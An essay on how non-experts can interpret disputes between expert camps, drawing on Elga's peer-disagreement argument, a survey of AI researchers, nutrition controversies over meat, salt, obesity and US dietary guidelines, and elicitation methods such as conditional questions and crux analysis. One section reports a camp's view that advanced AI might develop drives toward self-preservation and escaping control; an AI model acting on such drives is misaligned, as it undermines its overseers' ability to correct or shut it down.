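Two camps of experts may dismiss each other without either being unreasonable. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the conciliatory view that people should give a peer's judgment the same weight as their own. He imagines two friends who judge the winners of a long series of close races. If one friend always favoured her own verdict when they disagreed, she would eventually conclude, absurdly in Elga's view, that she was the better judge without ever having learned who won.

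Elga defines a peer more narrowly than most philosophers do. A person counts an adviser as a peer on a question if she thinks the two of them would be equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed about it. Being clever, honest and well informed is not enough. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have already discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too, and she does not have to give Beth's view equal weight. Elga thinks many political disputes are like this, whereas a multiplication problem is easy to separate from other controversies.

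One objection is that Ann should treat the whole cluster of issues as a single question, so that she can't hold Beth's answers within it against her. Elga replies that if Ann sets aside that much of her outlook, she has no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. Ann may think Beth is excellent at mathematics, but her view of how well mathematical ability predicts good moral judgment depends partly on her own moral views.

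Scientists seem to differ in how readily they doubt dissenters. For *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues surveyed 3,367 people, including climate scientists and astrophysicists who study cosmic rays. The climate scientists were more inclined than the astrophysicists to doubt that dissenters in their own field were as well informed as other experts. The researchers suggest that this is because climate scientists often meet political pundits posing as experts, while cosmic-ray physicists work with sparse data and large uncertainties. On Elga's account, the difference could be reasonable, because a dissenter in a field that has settled many connected questions may have got several of them wrong.

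An outsider cannot discount one camp in the way Ann discounts Beth. Ann relies on her views about the connected issues, and an outsider who has no such views could adopt Ann's only by taking her side. Elga's argument also does not imply that the outsider should consider the two experts equally reliable. The outsider is in roughly the position Ann is in after setting aside her views on all the connected issues. Without further evidence, the outsider has no better grounds for giving each expert a 50 percent chance of being right than for a split of 70 and 30, even though equal chances may look neutral.

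The argument is more useful for interpreting what the camps say about each other. When one camp calls the other incompetent because of its conclusions on connected issues, it is mostly repeating the original dispute. But an outsider can check a complaint about faked data or faulty arithmetic without taking a side on those issues. So she should ask each camp to name mistakes that its opponents would admit were mistakes.

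Elga's rule is also risky for outsiders who do have opinions. Following it usually means deferring most to advisers who agree with you on connected issues, so a minister who followed it might trust mainly experts who shared her politics. Elga does say, though, that people should listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that opponents who share most of one's outlook may still be peers. Rival scientific camps often share a great deal, and an outsider can compare their work on the questions where they accept the same tests.

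### What one survey of AI experts found

The AI risk debate shows how hard it can be to tell ignorance from informed rejection. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited 1,090 people to take a survey and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The respondents' answers formed two clusters. People in one tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in the other tended to see advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself and escape control.

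Respondents also rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. Everyone knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Safety researchers knew the safety ideas better but were somewhat less familiar with the machine-learning ones, especially the harder ones.

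According to the paper's abstract, only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. That does not fit the 63 percent figure, which implies that at least 37 percent knew a little about it. In the body of the paper, 21 percent is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, so the abstract understates how much the experts knew.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people. Of those who knew that idea at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

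We would see the same figures if sceptics had looked briefly at the safety literature, found it empty and read no further. One of Field's respondents complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Few astronomers can explain how astrologers divide the sky into houses, but we wouldn't expect learning this to make them believe in astrology. People could also become worried first, then go into safety research and learn its vocabulary. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post from the worried camp, offers another explanation, which is that most machine-learning researchers have no firm beliefs about advanced AI and assume things will go well until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise.

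Field's data count against the simplest version of the first explanation but do not settle the matter. Participants read a short passage, either a warning about technology or AI or an ordinary news article about AI, and the warnings produced no clear change in their beliefs. But reading for less than five minutes is a weak test of what a month of study would do. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most barely knew the name of the theory that predicts this.

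The survey contains very few safety researchers. They made up 9.3 percent of respondents, and their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only about seven of them. Most came from a single fellowship programme, so their views may not be very independent. People who already cared about the subject may also have been more likely to reply. Of all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main worries, and concludes that existential risk was not one of them. The two results are compatible, since people can agree that a risk deserves concern without naming it as one of their main worries.

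### Questions to put to the experts

Asking each camp to state the other's case to the other's satisfaction tests familiarity better than a vocabulary quiz does. Goldman separates a field's primary questions, which its researchers want to answer, from secondary questions about what evidence and arguments exist and what leading researchers make of them. The outsider cannot mark answers to the primary questions, but the opposing camp can mark answers to many of the secondary ones. Each camp could write a page on its opponents' best case, and the opponents could correct it. If the opponents seem impossible to satisfy, the outsider can mix the page with several the opponents wrote themselves and see whether other members of the opponents' camp can pick it out.

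If sceptics pass this test and remain sceptical, unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't explain their scepticism. If they fail, the outsider should give less weight to their dismissal of the other camp, but not necessarily to their claims about their own subject. The astronomer might fail a test on astrology and still be right to dismiss it. She could, however, give a reason for not studying it that an outsider can check, such as a long record of failed predictions.

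The outsider should also write down exactly what question each person is an expert on, and the evidence for that expertise. "Has spent ten years measuring how far maize pollen travels" is more useful than "plant scientist". An engineer who trains language models may know a great deal about how current systems fail. A safety researcher may know the experiments on whether systems pick up goals their designers did not intend. Neither learns from this work whether governments would notice a dangerous system and act in time, but an estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on that too. If nobody on the list is an expert on a question that matters to the decision, the outsider should look for someone who is, and until then treat every answer to it as a guess.

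## Nutrition science: one estimate, two standards of evidence

Two camps can accept much the same estimate and still give the public opposite advice. In October 2019 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption* (Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2019), a guideline by NutriRECS, an international group that applies the methods of clinical guidelines to diet. It suggested that adults keep eating as much red and processed meat as they already did. Most official advice was to eat less. US guidelines recommended about one serving of red meat a week, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed processed meat as carcinogenic and red meat as probably carcinogenic.

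### What the meat panel found

The panel had 14 members from seven countries, three of them from outside medicine and health care. The panel relied on reviews of randomised trials and cohort studies. In cohort studies, researchers record what people eat and follow them for years to see who falls ill. The reviewers estimated the effect of eating three fewer servings a week, which the panel considered a realistic cut.

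| Outcome | Fewer per 1,000 people, unprocessed red meat | Certainty | Fewer per 1,000 people, processed meat | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular deaths, over 10.8 years | 4 | Very low | 4 | Very low |
| Type 2 diabetes, over 10.8 years | 6 | Low | 12 | Very low |
| Cancer deaths, over a lifetime | 7 | Low | 8 | Low |

These figures come from cohort studies, some of which had more than two million participants combined. The guideline's text describes the link between unprocessed red meat and cardiovascular death as statistically non-significant, although its table lists it as significant. The 12 randomised trials, with 54,000 participants, suggested little or no effect, but they were a weak test of meat's effects. Most of the participants came from one trial, the Women's Health Initiative, which assigned women to a low-fat diet. Those women cut their red meat by only 20 percent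 compared with the control group, according to the NutriRECS protocol, Johnston, Alonso-Coello and colleagues' *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* (2018).

Eleven of the 14 panellists voted to recommend that people keep eating as much meat as they do now, and three voted for a weak recommendation to eat less. The majority's recommendation was also weak, which means they thought most well-informed people would keep eating meat but a minority would reasonably cut down. Their main reasons were that the evidence of harm was uncertain, the possible benefit of eating less was very small, and people like meat.

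The evidence for the third reason is no better than the evidence for the first. The panel reviewed 54 articles and found that most meat eaters were attached to meat and unwilling to give it up, but it rated this evidence low-certainty too. One problem was that the studies had not specifically asked about the health benefits that might persuade people to eat less, so the panel had to guess what people would choose after seeing the table above.

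Johnston and colleagues also doubted that meat causes the harm at all. They reasoned that if it did, studies of meat itself should find stronger associations than studies of whole diets in which meat is one component. Instead, eating three fewer servings of unprocessed red meat a week was associated with 7 fewer cancer deaths per 1,000, and eating a diet low in meat with 12 fewer. This is a poor test because people who eat little meat often eat more vegetables and fibre, so a whole diet could have a larger effect even if meat did some of the damage. It also compares a fixed cut in meat with differences in diet of no fixed size. The panel conceded that meat might have a very small causal effect.

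### What the critics disputed

The critics objected mainly to how the panel interpreted its evidence, not to its arithmetic. Researchers at Harvard's school of public health argued against the panel using its own results, which linked eating less meat with less disease. In *Red and Processed Meats and Health Risks*, Qian, Riddle and colleagues (2020) objected that the panel had graded the evidence by a system designed chiefly for drugs and other clinical treatments. They also said the panel had paid too little attention to what people would eat instead of meat.

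The second complaint has some support in the panel's documents. The question in the NutriRECS protocol mentioned replacing meat with fish, white meat or a vegetarian diet, but the guideline's final question compared diets lower and higher in meat without naming a replacement. Swapping a steak for lentils may do more good than swapping it for white bread, so "the effect of eating less meat" is unclear unless the replacement is specified, just as "the effect of lowering cholesterol" is unclear unless the kind of cholesterol is specified.

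The two sides also took different perspectives. The panel explicitly took that of an individual deciding what to eat, not a public health authority. If the association is causal, 7 fewer cancer deaths per 1,000 means that an individual has a 0.7 percent chance of avoiding death from cancer by eating less meat for life. In a country of 40 million adults, it means 280,000 fewer cancer deaths over their lifetimes if everyone makes the change. The diabetes figure for unprocessed red meat would mean about 22,000 fewer cases a year. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term "prevention paradox" to describe how a measure can do a great deal for a population but offer little to each person who takes part.

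The panel also left out the environment and animal welfare, because it thought them hard to combine with health and lacked the resources to review them properly. Johnston and colleagues accepted that a government might reasonably limit meat out of concern about global warming.

### How GRADE rates evidence

The panel's certainty ratings came from GRADE, the most widely used system for grading medical evidence. A panel that uses it works through five steps:

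1. It specifies the people, the change, the comparison and the outcomes, and decides which outcomes matter most. The meat panel ranked death, heart attacks, diabetes and cancer above cholesterol and blood pressure.
2. It gives the evidence on each outcome a starting grade. Randomised trials start at "high" and observational studies, including cohorts, at "low". The other two grades are "moderate" and "very low".
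3. It lowers the grade for badly conducted studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished.
4. It can raise the grade of observational evidence if the effect is large, if risk rises steadily with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect. A doubling or halving of risk usually counts as large.
5. It weighs certainty together with benefits, harms, costs and people's values, and makes a strong or weak recommendation.

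Observational studies start with a low rating because of confounding. People who eat little meat also tend to smoke less and exercise more. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, and those measurements are often imprecise. Random assignment also balances the unmeasured differences, apart from chance. For example, cohort studies suggested that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease after menopause, but large trials later found no such benefit.

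Observational evidence that starts at a low grade can still be raised. Heavy smokers get lung cancer more than ten times as often as people who never smoked, so evidence on smoking can reach a high grade without a trial. The associations with meat are far smaller. They show a dose–response pattern, which could have raised the grade, but the meat panel declined to raise it because confounding could produce the same pattern. Newer GRADE guidance lets observational studies start at "high" if reviewers assess their biases with a detailed checklist, but reviewers then usually lower the grade for confounding.

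### Rival standards for diet research

Some nutrition researchers have proposed other systems, such as NutriGrade (Schwingshackl and colleagues, 2016), which scores a body of evidence out of ten. Cohort evidence can earn two points for study quality, two for a large effect and one for a dose–response pattern. The other five points cover precision, consistency, directness, and freedom from publication bias and funding bias. Eight points count as high certainty, so cohort studies can reach the top grade without a large effect.

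HEALM, from Katz, Karlsen and colleagues (2019), combines different types of study. Laboratory work can show how a food might cause disease, short trials can show what it does to cholesterol or blood sugar, and cohorts can show who falls ill decades later. Evidence gets the highest grade when these types of study agree. Katz also helped lead the campaign against the NutriRECS papers, and the group he founded asked the journal to hold back their publication.

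The choice of grading system greatly changes the grade. Qian and colleagues reported that under NutriGrade the evidence linking red and processed meat to diabetes is high quality, whereas the NutriRECS panel had rated it low or very low. Even a single scoring rule can change the grade. *Intake of Unprocessed and Processed Meat and the Association with Cardiovascular Disease*, an overview of published reviews, rated the evidence in a review by Zeraatkar and colleagues as moderate because that review found a dose–response pattern. This seems to be the same review the NutriRECS panel used when it refused to give credit for the pattern.

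The case for a separate standard is mostly practical. Nobody can assign thousands of people to eat beef or beans for 30 years and expect them to comply. Johnston and colleagues themselves said that better evidence on meat may not be possible. Under GRADE, the evidence might therefore stay at "low" no matter how many careful cohort studies agree, and a food company could cite that rating indefinitely.

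GRADE's defenders reply that other evidence does not become more certain just because a trial is impossible. If nobody can find out whether meat causes cancer, they argue, the grade should be low, and a system that calls the same evidence "high" has only lowered its standard. Johnston and colleagues cite earlier low-fat recommendations as an example of confident dietary advice that proved misleading.

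Comparisons between cohorts and trials give each side some support. In 2021 Schwingshackl and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence on 97 pairs of dietary exposure and disease, many of them involving vitamins and other micronutrients. The estimates differed by about 9 percent on average. That is reassuring for an association that doubles a risk, but much less so for meat, where many associations are only around 10 or 20 percent.

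The defenders of GRADE seem right about what "low certainty" means, and the critics seem right about how people misuse the label. It describes how far the true effect may be from the estimate. It does not mean that the effect is probably zero, or that a government should wait. GRADE allows a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence in some circumstances, such as when the possible harm is catastrophic. How much certainty to require before acting is a separate decision that depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting.

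### Who cites whom about salt

Camps that apply different standards for long enough can end up with different literatures. Most public health organisations want whole populations to eat less salt, because salt raises blood pressure. Opponents think that very low intakes may also be harmful. *Why do we think we know what we know?* (Trinquart, Johns and Galea, 2016) mapped this dispute without taking a side.

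The researchers searched for every report up to September 2014 on salt and cardiovascular disease or death, and found 269. Of these, 68 were original studies, 14 were systematic reviews, 11 were guidelines and 176 were comments, letters or informal reviews. Two of the researchers judged that 54 percent of the reports supported the claim that population-wide salt reduction prevents disease or death, 33 percent contradicted it and 13 percent were inconclusive. The researchers then modelled the 2,156 citations among the reports, adjusting for each report's type, its date and the standing of its journal. The odds that one report cited another were 1.51 times as high if the two shared a conclusion.

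The 643 authors were more divided than the citations. Roughly five of every six co-authorships linked people who held the same position. About a quarter of the authors on each side wrote three quarters of that side's reports.

Systematic reviews are supposed to gather all the relevant evidence, but reviews of salt reduction often included different studies. Ten reviews covered 48 original studies, but if one review included a study, the chance that another did too was only 27 percent. For randomised trials it was 15 percent. Reviews that contradicted the case for salt reduction included 41.5 percent of the contradictory studies, compared with 14.4 percent in the other reviews. Supportive reviews similarly included a larger share of the supportive studies. An honest rule about which studies to include can also determine the conclusion, so the reviewers may not have picked studies to suit themselves.

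Some of the separation may be innocent, because scientists cite their own earlier work and reviews with different purposes need different studies. The analysis also did not distinguish citations that criticise a study from those that praise it, and a map of citations cannot show who is right. In a published reply, Neal (2016), who chaired the Australian division of a salt-reduction campaign, argued that the balance of evidence strongly favours less salt and that supporters are more than "an opinionated, obdurate bunch". O'Donnell (2016) observed that few subjects in public health produce such polemical readings of the research.

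Neal later led a study that both camps could hardly ignore. His team gave a salt substitute to people in half of 600 Chinese villages, and followed about 21,000 people who had a history of stroke or were older with high blood pressure. In 2021 they reported 14 percent fewer strokes among those who used it. The result gives a minister good evidence about a product people can buy, but it does not settle the whole dispute, because the substitute replaced part of the sodium with potassium, which also lowers blood pressure.

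### Two accounts of obesity

The salt camps want to explain the same heart attacks and strokes, but obesity researchers disagree about what needs explaining. They all accept that people who gain fat take in more energy than they burn. In the energy-balance account, set out by Hall and colleagues (2022) in *The energy balance model of obesity*, the question is why people eat so much. Its answer is that the brain regulates appetite, mostly without our noticing, and that cheap, tasty, energy-dense food pushes intake up, which adds body fat.

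Supporters of the carbohydrate–insulin model think an explanation of obesity must show why fat tissue stores so much energy. *The carbohydrate-insulin model* (Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) argues that refined starch and sugar raise insulin, which directs energy into fat cells. This leaves less energy in the blood for the rest of the body, so people get hungrier and may burn less. On this account, overeating is a result of gaining fat. Supporters therefore think "they ate too much" can be true of people with obesity without explaining why they gained fat.

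The Nutrition Science Initiative, a foundation whose founders favoured the carbohydrate–insulin account, tried to settle the matter by funding researchers who doubted it. In the first trial, which Hall and colleagues reported in 2016, 17 overweight or obese men lived in research wards for eight weeks. They ate a high-carbohydrate diet for four weeks and then a very low-carbohydrate diet with the same calories. Insulin fell sharply, but the men did not lose fat any faster, and they burned only about 57 more calories a day when measured in a sealed chamber. A second method gave an increase of about 151 calories a day.

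Hall read this as strong evidence against the carbohydrate–insulin account, which had led people to expect a much larger rise. Supporters of the account replied that the trial was a pilot without a control group, that the men were already losing weight on the first diet, and that the body needs longer to adapt. The partners fell out, and the larger planned follow-up trial never took place.

Later trials had a similar reception. In 2018 Ludwig's group, funded by the same foundation, reported on a 20-week trial of 164 people who had recently lost weight. The group found that participants burned about 209 more calories a day on a low-carbohydrate diet than on a high-carbohydrate one. Hall objected that the difference depended on using a baseline from after the weight loss, whereas the original plan had used one from before it. Ludwig's group answered that they had made the change before seeing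 the results, and that the later baseline was the right one.

In 2021 Hall's group let 20 people eat as much as they wanted on each of two diets for two weeks. They ate about 700 fewer calories a day on the low-fat, high-carbohydrate diet than on the low-carbohydrate diet, although the low-fat diet raised their insulin more. Ludwig's side said that two weeks was too short and that the effects of the first diet carried over into the second.

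The foundation also paid for a year-long trial of 609 adults at Stanford. Those on a healthy low-fat diet lost an average of about 5.3 kilograms and those on a healthy low-carbohydrate diet lost about 6.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Supporters of the carbohydrate–insulin account can point out that both groups had to cut sugar and refined flour, so the trial barely tested their claim.

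These results count against the simplest version of the carbohydrate–insulin account, that lowering insulin is enough to make people eat less or lose fat quickly. They are weaker evidence about what years of eating refined carbohydrates do to the body. The two sides had agreed to a trial without settling which results would count against each account, a step that an adversarial collaboration is supposed to include. A health minister who wants people to consume fewer sugary drinks need not wait for the two sides to agree, because both would welcome that change.

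### Rival reviews in the 2025–2030 US guidelines

The US government recently chose between rival reviews when it wrote its Dietary Guidelines, which shape school lunches, military meals and other federal programmes. The usual outside committee of scientists, the Dietary Guidelines Advisory Committee (2024), submitted its report in December 2024. The next administration set the report aside, commissioned new reviews from nine scientists and released its guidelines on 7 January 2026.

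The US health department (HHS) published the new reviews in *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*. Its main complaint is that the committee examined every question through a "health equity lens", taking account of race, culture and income. HHS wanted to establish the best diet first and deal with access and cost afterwards. Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* replies that attention to these differences is essential to public health advice. This is a framing dispute over whether to ask which diet is healthiest or which advice would make a varied population healthier. According to HHS's table, the guidelines adopted 14 of the committee's 56 recommendations in full and 12 in part, and rejected 30.

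HHS also changed the standard of evidence. It adopted parts of GRADE, gave priority to randomised trials and treated cohort studies mainly as a source of hypotheses. On this basis, it rated the evidence against processed meat as low-certainty, but still thought it was prudent to limit such meat. It also concluded that trials do not show a benefit from cutting saturated fat below 10 percent of calories.

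That conclusion depends partly on which trials are included. HHS excluded an often-cited trial from Oslo because the treatment group also ate large amounts of oily fish and gave up the hydrogenated fats that supplied a quarter of the control group's calories. The exclusion is reasonable, but other reviewers who also used GRADE have made different choices and reached a different conclusion. A 2020 Cochrane review by Hooper and colleagues found moderate-certainty evidence that eating less saturated fat reduces cardiovascular events by about 17 percent, though it found little effect on deaths.

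HHS requires strong causal evidence, ideally from trials, for advice that could favour highly processed foods. It does not require this for advice against those foods, and it admits that most of the evidence linking them to disease is observational. So cohort studies are enough to warn people off packaged snacks but not to recommend soybean oil over butter. The rationale is that recommending new industrial foods should require proof, while recommending traditional ones should not. An outsider should record this choice about the burden of proof as a value judgment, since no review of the evidence could have produced it.

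In a letter published by the consumer group CSPI, 210 researchers, doctors and dietitians defended the committee's advice to eat more plant protein and less red meat (*Health and science professionals question scientific basis of 2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines*, 2026). They objected that the new reviewers had not searched the literature systematically and that seven of the nine had ties to food and supplement companies, including the meat and dairy industries. HHS describes some of its reviews as systematic, says two independent reviewers checked each one, and published the authors' interests itself. In August 2026 a group that promotes plant-based diets sued to have the guidelines withdrawn (Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, *Physicians Sue Government to Withdraw Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, 2026).

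From the other side, the journalist Nina Teicholz and the nutrition researcher Zoë Harcombe, both quoted by the Institute for Optimum Nutrition, complained that the government had kept the 10 percent limit on saturated fat. Teicholz said nobody could eat butter, tallow and red meat and stay within the limit.

Opponents of saturated fat saw the same inconsistency. Nestle (2026), in *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*, praised the advice to eat real food but pointed out that the guidelines encourage sources of saturated fat while limiting the fat itself. The limit is ten percent of calories, or about 22 grams in a 2,000-calorie diet. Three cups of whole milk would meet the guidelines' daily dairy goal and contain about 14 grams. A tablespoon of butter adds 7, which leaves about a gram for meat and everything else.

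### What a health minister could have done about meat

A health minister who read the NutriRECS guideline and the attacks on it in 2019 would have found both sides more useful after writing down the two questions separately. Otherwise, the minister could have mistaken the dispute for one about whether meat is harmful and tried to pick a winner.

| | Advice to one person | Public policy |
|---|---|---|
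| Question | Would this adult, knowing the risks, want to eat three fewer servings of meat a week? | Should the government try to lower average meat consumption? |
| Size of the effect | 7 fewer cancer deaths per 1,000 people over a lifetime, if red meat is the cause | 280,000 fewer among 40 million adults, on the same assumption |
| What else matters | How much the person enjoys meat, and their other health risks | Whether the policy would work, its cost, what people would eat instead, the climate and animal welfare |
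| Who has answered it | The NutriRECS panel | Not the NutriRECS panel, which chose the individual's perspective |

For the first question, the minister could have asked doctors to give patients the figures and the certainty ratings and let them decide. Someone who loves bacon and someone who hardly cares about it could reasonably make different choices. The three panellists who voted for a weak recommendation to eat less would probably have accepted this, because a weak recommendation in either direction allows for the patient's preferences.

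The second question needed evidence that the panel had not gathered. A minister considering a change to school and hospital menus would want to know how much less meat people would eat overall, and whether they would eat beans or white bread instead. The minister would also need to consider how likely it is that meat causes the harm, but would not have to be certain. Changing a menu is cheap and easy to reverse, so a moderate chance of preventing thousands of illnesses might justify it. A heavy tax on meat would need a stronger case, because it would cost poor families more and cause more resentment.

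The minister could have asked both camps for the probability that replacing three servings of processed meat a week with beans would prevent at least five cases of diabetes per 1,000 adults over ten years. Neither a GRADE rating of "very low" nor a NutriGrade rating of "high" gives that probability. Both camps could have estimated it without giving up their standards of evidence, though they would still have disagreed about how likely it is that meat causes cancer or diabetes.

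## Getting answers that both camps accept as answers

Both camps in the meat dispute could answer the question about replacing processed meat with beans because it specified the foods, the disease, the size of the effect and the period. Finding such questions is much of the work of elicitation, the use of structured procedures to get experts to state their judgments. There are at least four ways to find them: splitting a disputed term into observable outcomes, asking conditional questions, asking each camp the other's question as well as its own, and letting each expert choose what to compare and by what standard.

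### Splitting a disputed term

Political psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, whether the two are equally rigid, or whether extremists on both sides are the most rigid. They have measured rigidity in dozens of ways. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together researchers who had published in support of each view. They listed 44 measures, rated each one separately, and discarded any that even one of them considered flawed or mixed up with ideology. The only measure left was how far people revise a political belief when they see evidence for it.

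The team then looked for test statements that were fair to both sides. For example, it paired the claim that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents with the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. In two studies totaling 6,181 participants, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is tiny. Extremists were also slightly more rigid than moderates, though less consistently in the first study than in the second.

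Every camp had approved the measure, so none could dismiss it afterwards. But someone who thinks of rigidity as a need for certainty learns little from a study of belief revision, and the researchers themselves limit their results to the one measure. They also chose not to agree beforehand on how large a difference would matter, so each could interpret a small effect in their own way. An outsider who splits a word like "safe" into separate outcomes would probably do better to keep several of them, including some that only one camp cares about, and to ask, before anyone sees the data, what size of effect would matter.

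### Conditional questions

An expert who thinks something will not happen can still say what would follow if it did. Suppose a government wants to bury nuclear waste. An engineer thinks water will almost certainly not reach the canisters in the next thousand years, and considers questions about contaminated wells a waste of time. A hydrologist worries about the wells. The government asks both how likely water is to reach the canisters and, if it does, how likely it is to contaminate a well.

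The engineer puts the chance that water reaches the canisters at 1 percent, and the hydrologist puts it at 50 percent. Both put the chance that wet canisters contaminate the wells at 40 percent. If the wells are safe as long as the canisters stay dry, the engineer's overall risk is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4 percent, and the hydrologist's is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. They seem to agree about the canisters and disagree about the rock, so the government should spend its research money on the rock.

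This approach fails if the engineer thinks the condition is impossible. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of X, so if X has no chance, the answer is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Even if she gives it a 1 percent chance, her answer can mislead. If she learned that water had got in, she might conclude that an earthquake had cracked the rock, and perhaps the canisters too. Her 40 percent would then be about earthquakes and the hydrologist's about slow seepage, so their agreement would be a coincidence. To avoid this, the question should specify how the water gets in.

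The question should also make clear whether someone causes the condition or only observes it. Towns with many police officers may have a lot of crime because crime led them to hire the officers, so a mayor can learn little from that pattern about what hiring more would do. If the condition never occurs, nobody can check the answers.

### Asking each camp the other's question

Experts who answer only their own camp's question may give an outsider two sets of answers that cannot be compared. Britain's farm trials of genetically modified (GM) crops are an example. The crops tolerated a herbicide, so farmers could spray it on the whole field. In results published in 2003, GM beet and spring oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the conventional crops, while GM maize was better. *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer* reports that some scientists said the trials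 had addressed the wrong question. These scientists wanted to compare the GM crops with conventionally bred crops that also tolerated a herbicide.

A minister could have asked both groups whether GM beet is worse for wildlife than the beet that farmers grow now, and whether it is worse than a conventionally bred beet that tolerates the same herbicide. Both groups might well have answered yes to the first question and no to the second. In that case the herbicide spraying would be doing the damage, and rules that covered only genetic modification would not prevent it.

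Experts may give careless answers to questions they dislike, or write zero in protest. They may also know little about the subject. For example, a molecular biologist's guess about farmland birds is worth less than an ecologist's. The form should have a space for "this question has no answer, because...", and the outsider should note which answers come from people who have worked on the question.

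### Letting each expert choose the options and criteria

Stirling and Mayer also ask who should decide whether the right question about a GM crop is "Is this safe?" or "What would be safest?" The first question is about the crop alone, while the second compares it with other ways of farming. Multicriteria mapping lets each expert decide. In *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (2001), Stirling and Mayer tried the method on GM oilseed rape in Britain in 1998 and 1999, at the height of the public dispute over GM food. They interviewed twelve leading figures who, according to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, came from GM firms, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities and environmental organisations.

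Each interview had the same steps:

1. The participant considered six options: organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three different policies. Participants could add their own options, and between them they added 18.
2. The participant listed the criteria for judging the options. The twelve came up with 117.
3. The participant gave each option two scores on each criterion, one on pessimistic assumptions and one on optimistic assumptions, and explained both.
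4. The participant weighted the criteria by importance.
5. A computer program combined scores and weights into a range for each option. The researchers varied the weights to see how much the results changed, and participants made revisions until the results reflected their views.

As a simplified example of the last steps, suppose a participant has only two criteria, wildlife with a weight of 0.6 and yield with a weight of 0.4. She scores organic farming between 70 and 90 for wildlife and between 30 and 50 for yield, so its weighted total ranges from 54 to 74. She scores a GM crop between 20 and 70 for wildlife and between 60 and 80 for yield, which gives 36 to 74. The two have the same best case, but the GM crop's worst case is much lower. If she swaps the weights, organic farming gets 46 to 66 and the GM crop 44 to 76, so the GM crop has the better best case and a worst case nearly as good.

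None of the participants, including those from government and industry, thought existing regulation covered all their criteria. They disagreed partly about weights and technical uncertainties, but mostly about framing, meaning which issues to include and how to define and measure them. The ranges also showed some overlap that had not been visible in the public argument. One industry participant scored organic farming level with any of the GM options, and one opponent of GM crops conceded that some GM options at their best might match some of the alternatives at their worst.

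Organic farming tended to do best overall, but I would not put much weight on that. A different twelve people could have produced a different ranking, and each participant's totals are on a private scale, so one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's. Unilever, a large food company, paid for the study, and Mayer directed GeneWatch UK, a group concerned about GM technology, so the study at least had links to both sides. A more basic problem is that nobody checks the scores against events, so the method records what experts believe and why, but doesn't show which of them are badly mistaken.

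The method also suits people who accept trade-offs better than those who object to something on principle. A participant who thinks genetic modification is wrong can refuse to score it. The STEPS Centre's *Methods Vignettes* lists this freedom as one of the method's strengths, and another is that the method does not automatically average the results. Such a refusal is useful to a minister, but it can't be included in the calculation.

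### The arithmetic of cruxes

Once the camps have answered the same questions, the outsider can look for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. Take an invented case. Camp A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a GM grass will become a serious weed in the wild within 20 years, and Camp B puts it at 1 percent. The possible crux is whether surveys will find the inserted gene in wild grasses within five years. Both camps answer the conditional questions:

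| | Now | If surveys find the gene | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Camp B | 1% | 4% | 0.25% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19 | 26 | 9.75 |

If the surveys find the gene, both camps become more worried and the gap between them grows from 19 points to 26. If they don't, the gap shrinks to 9.75. An outsider who thinks there is a 35 percent chance that the surveys will find the gene should expect a gap of 0.35 × 26 + 0.65 × 9.75, or about 15.4 points, which is about 3.6 points smaller than the current one. Even though the surveys could widen the gap, they would still be a good crux, because the result matters a great deal to both camps.

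The table also implies how likely each camp thinks the discovery is. Camp A must give it a 50 percent chance, because 20 is halfway between 10 and 30. Camp B must give it 20 percent, because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1. If either camp gives a different probability, its answers are inconsistent, and the outsider should ask it to revise them.

Using these probabilities, Camp A expects the gap to shrink to about 17.9 points, and Camp B expects it to shrink to 13. Neither camp expects its own estimate to change on average, since a camp that expected to raise its estimate later should raise it now. Each expects the other's estimate to move closer to its own, which may help persuade both to pay for the surveys.

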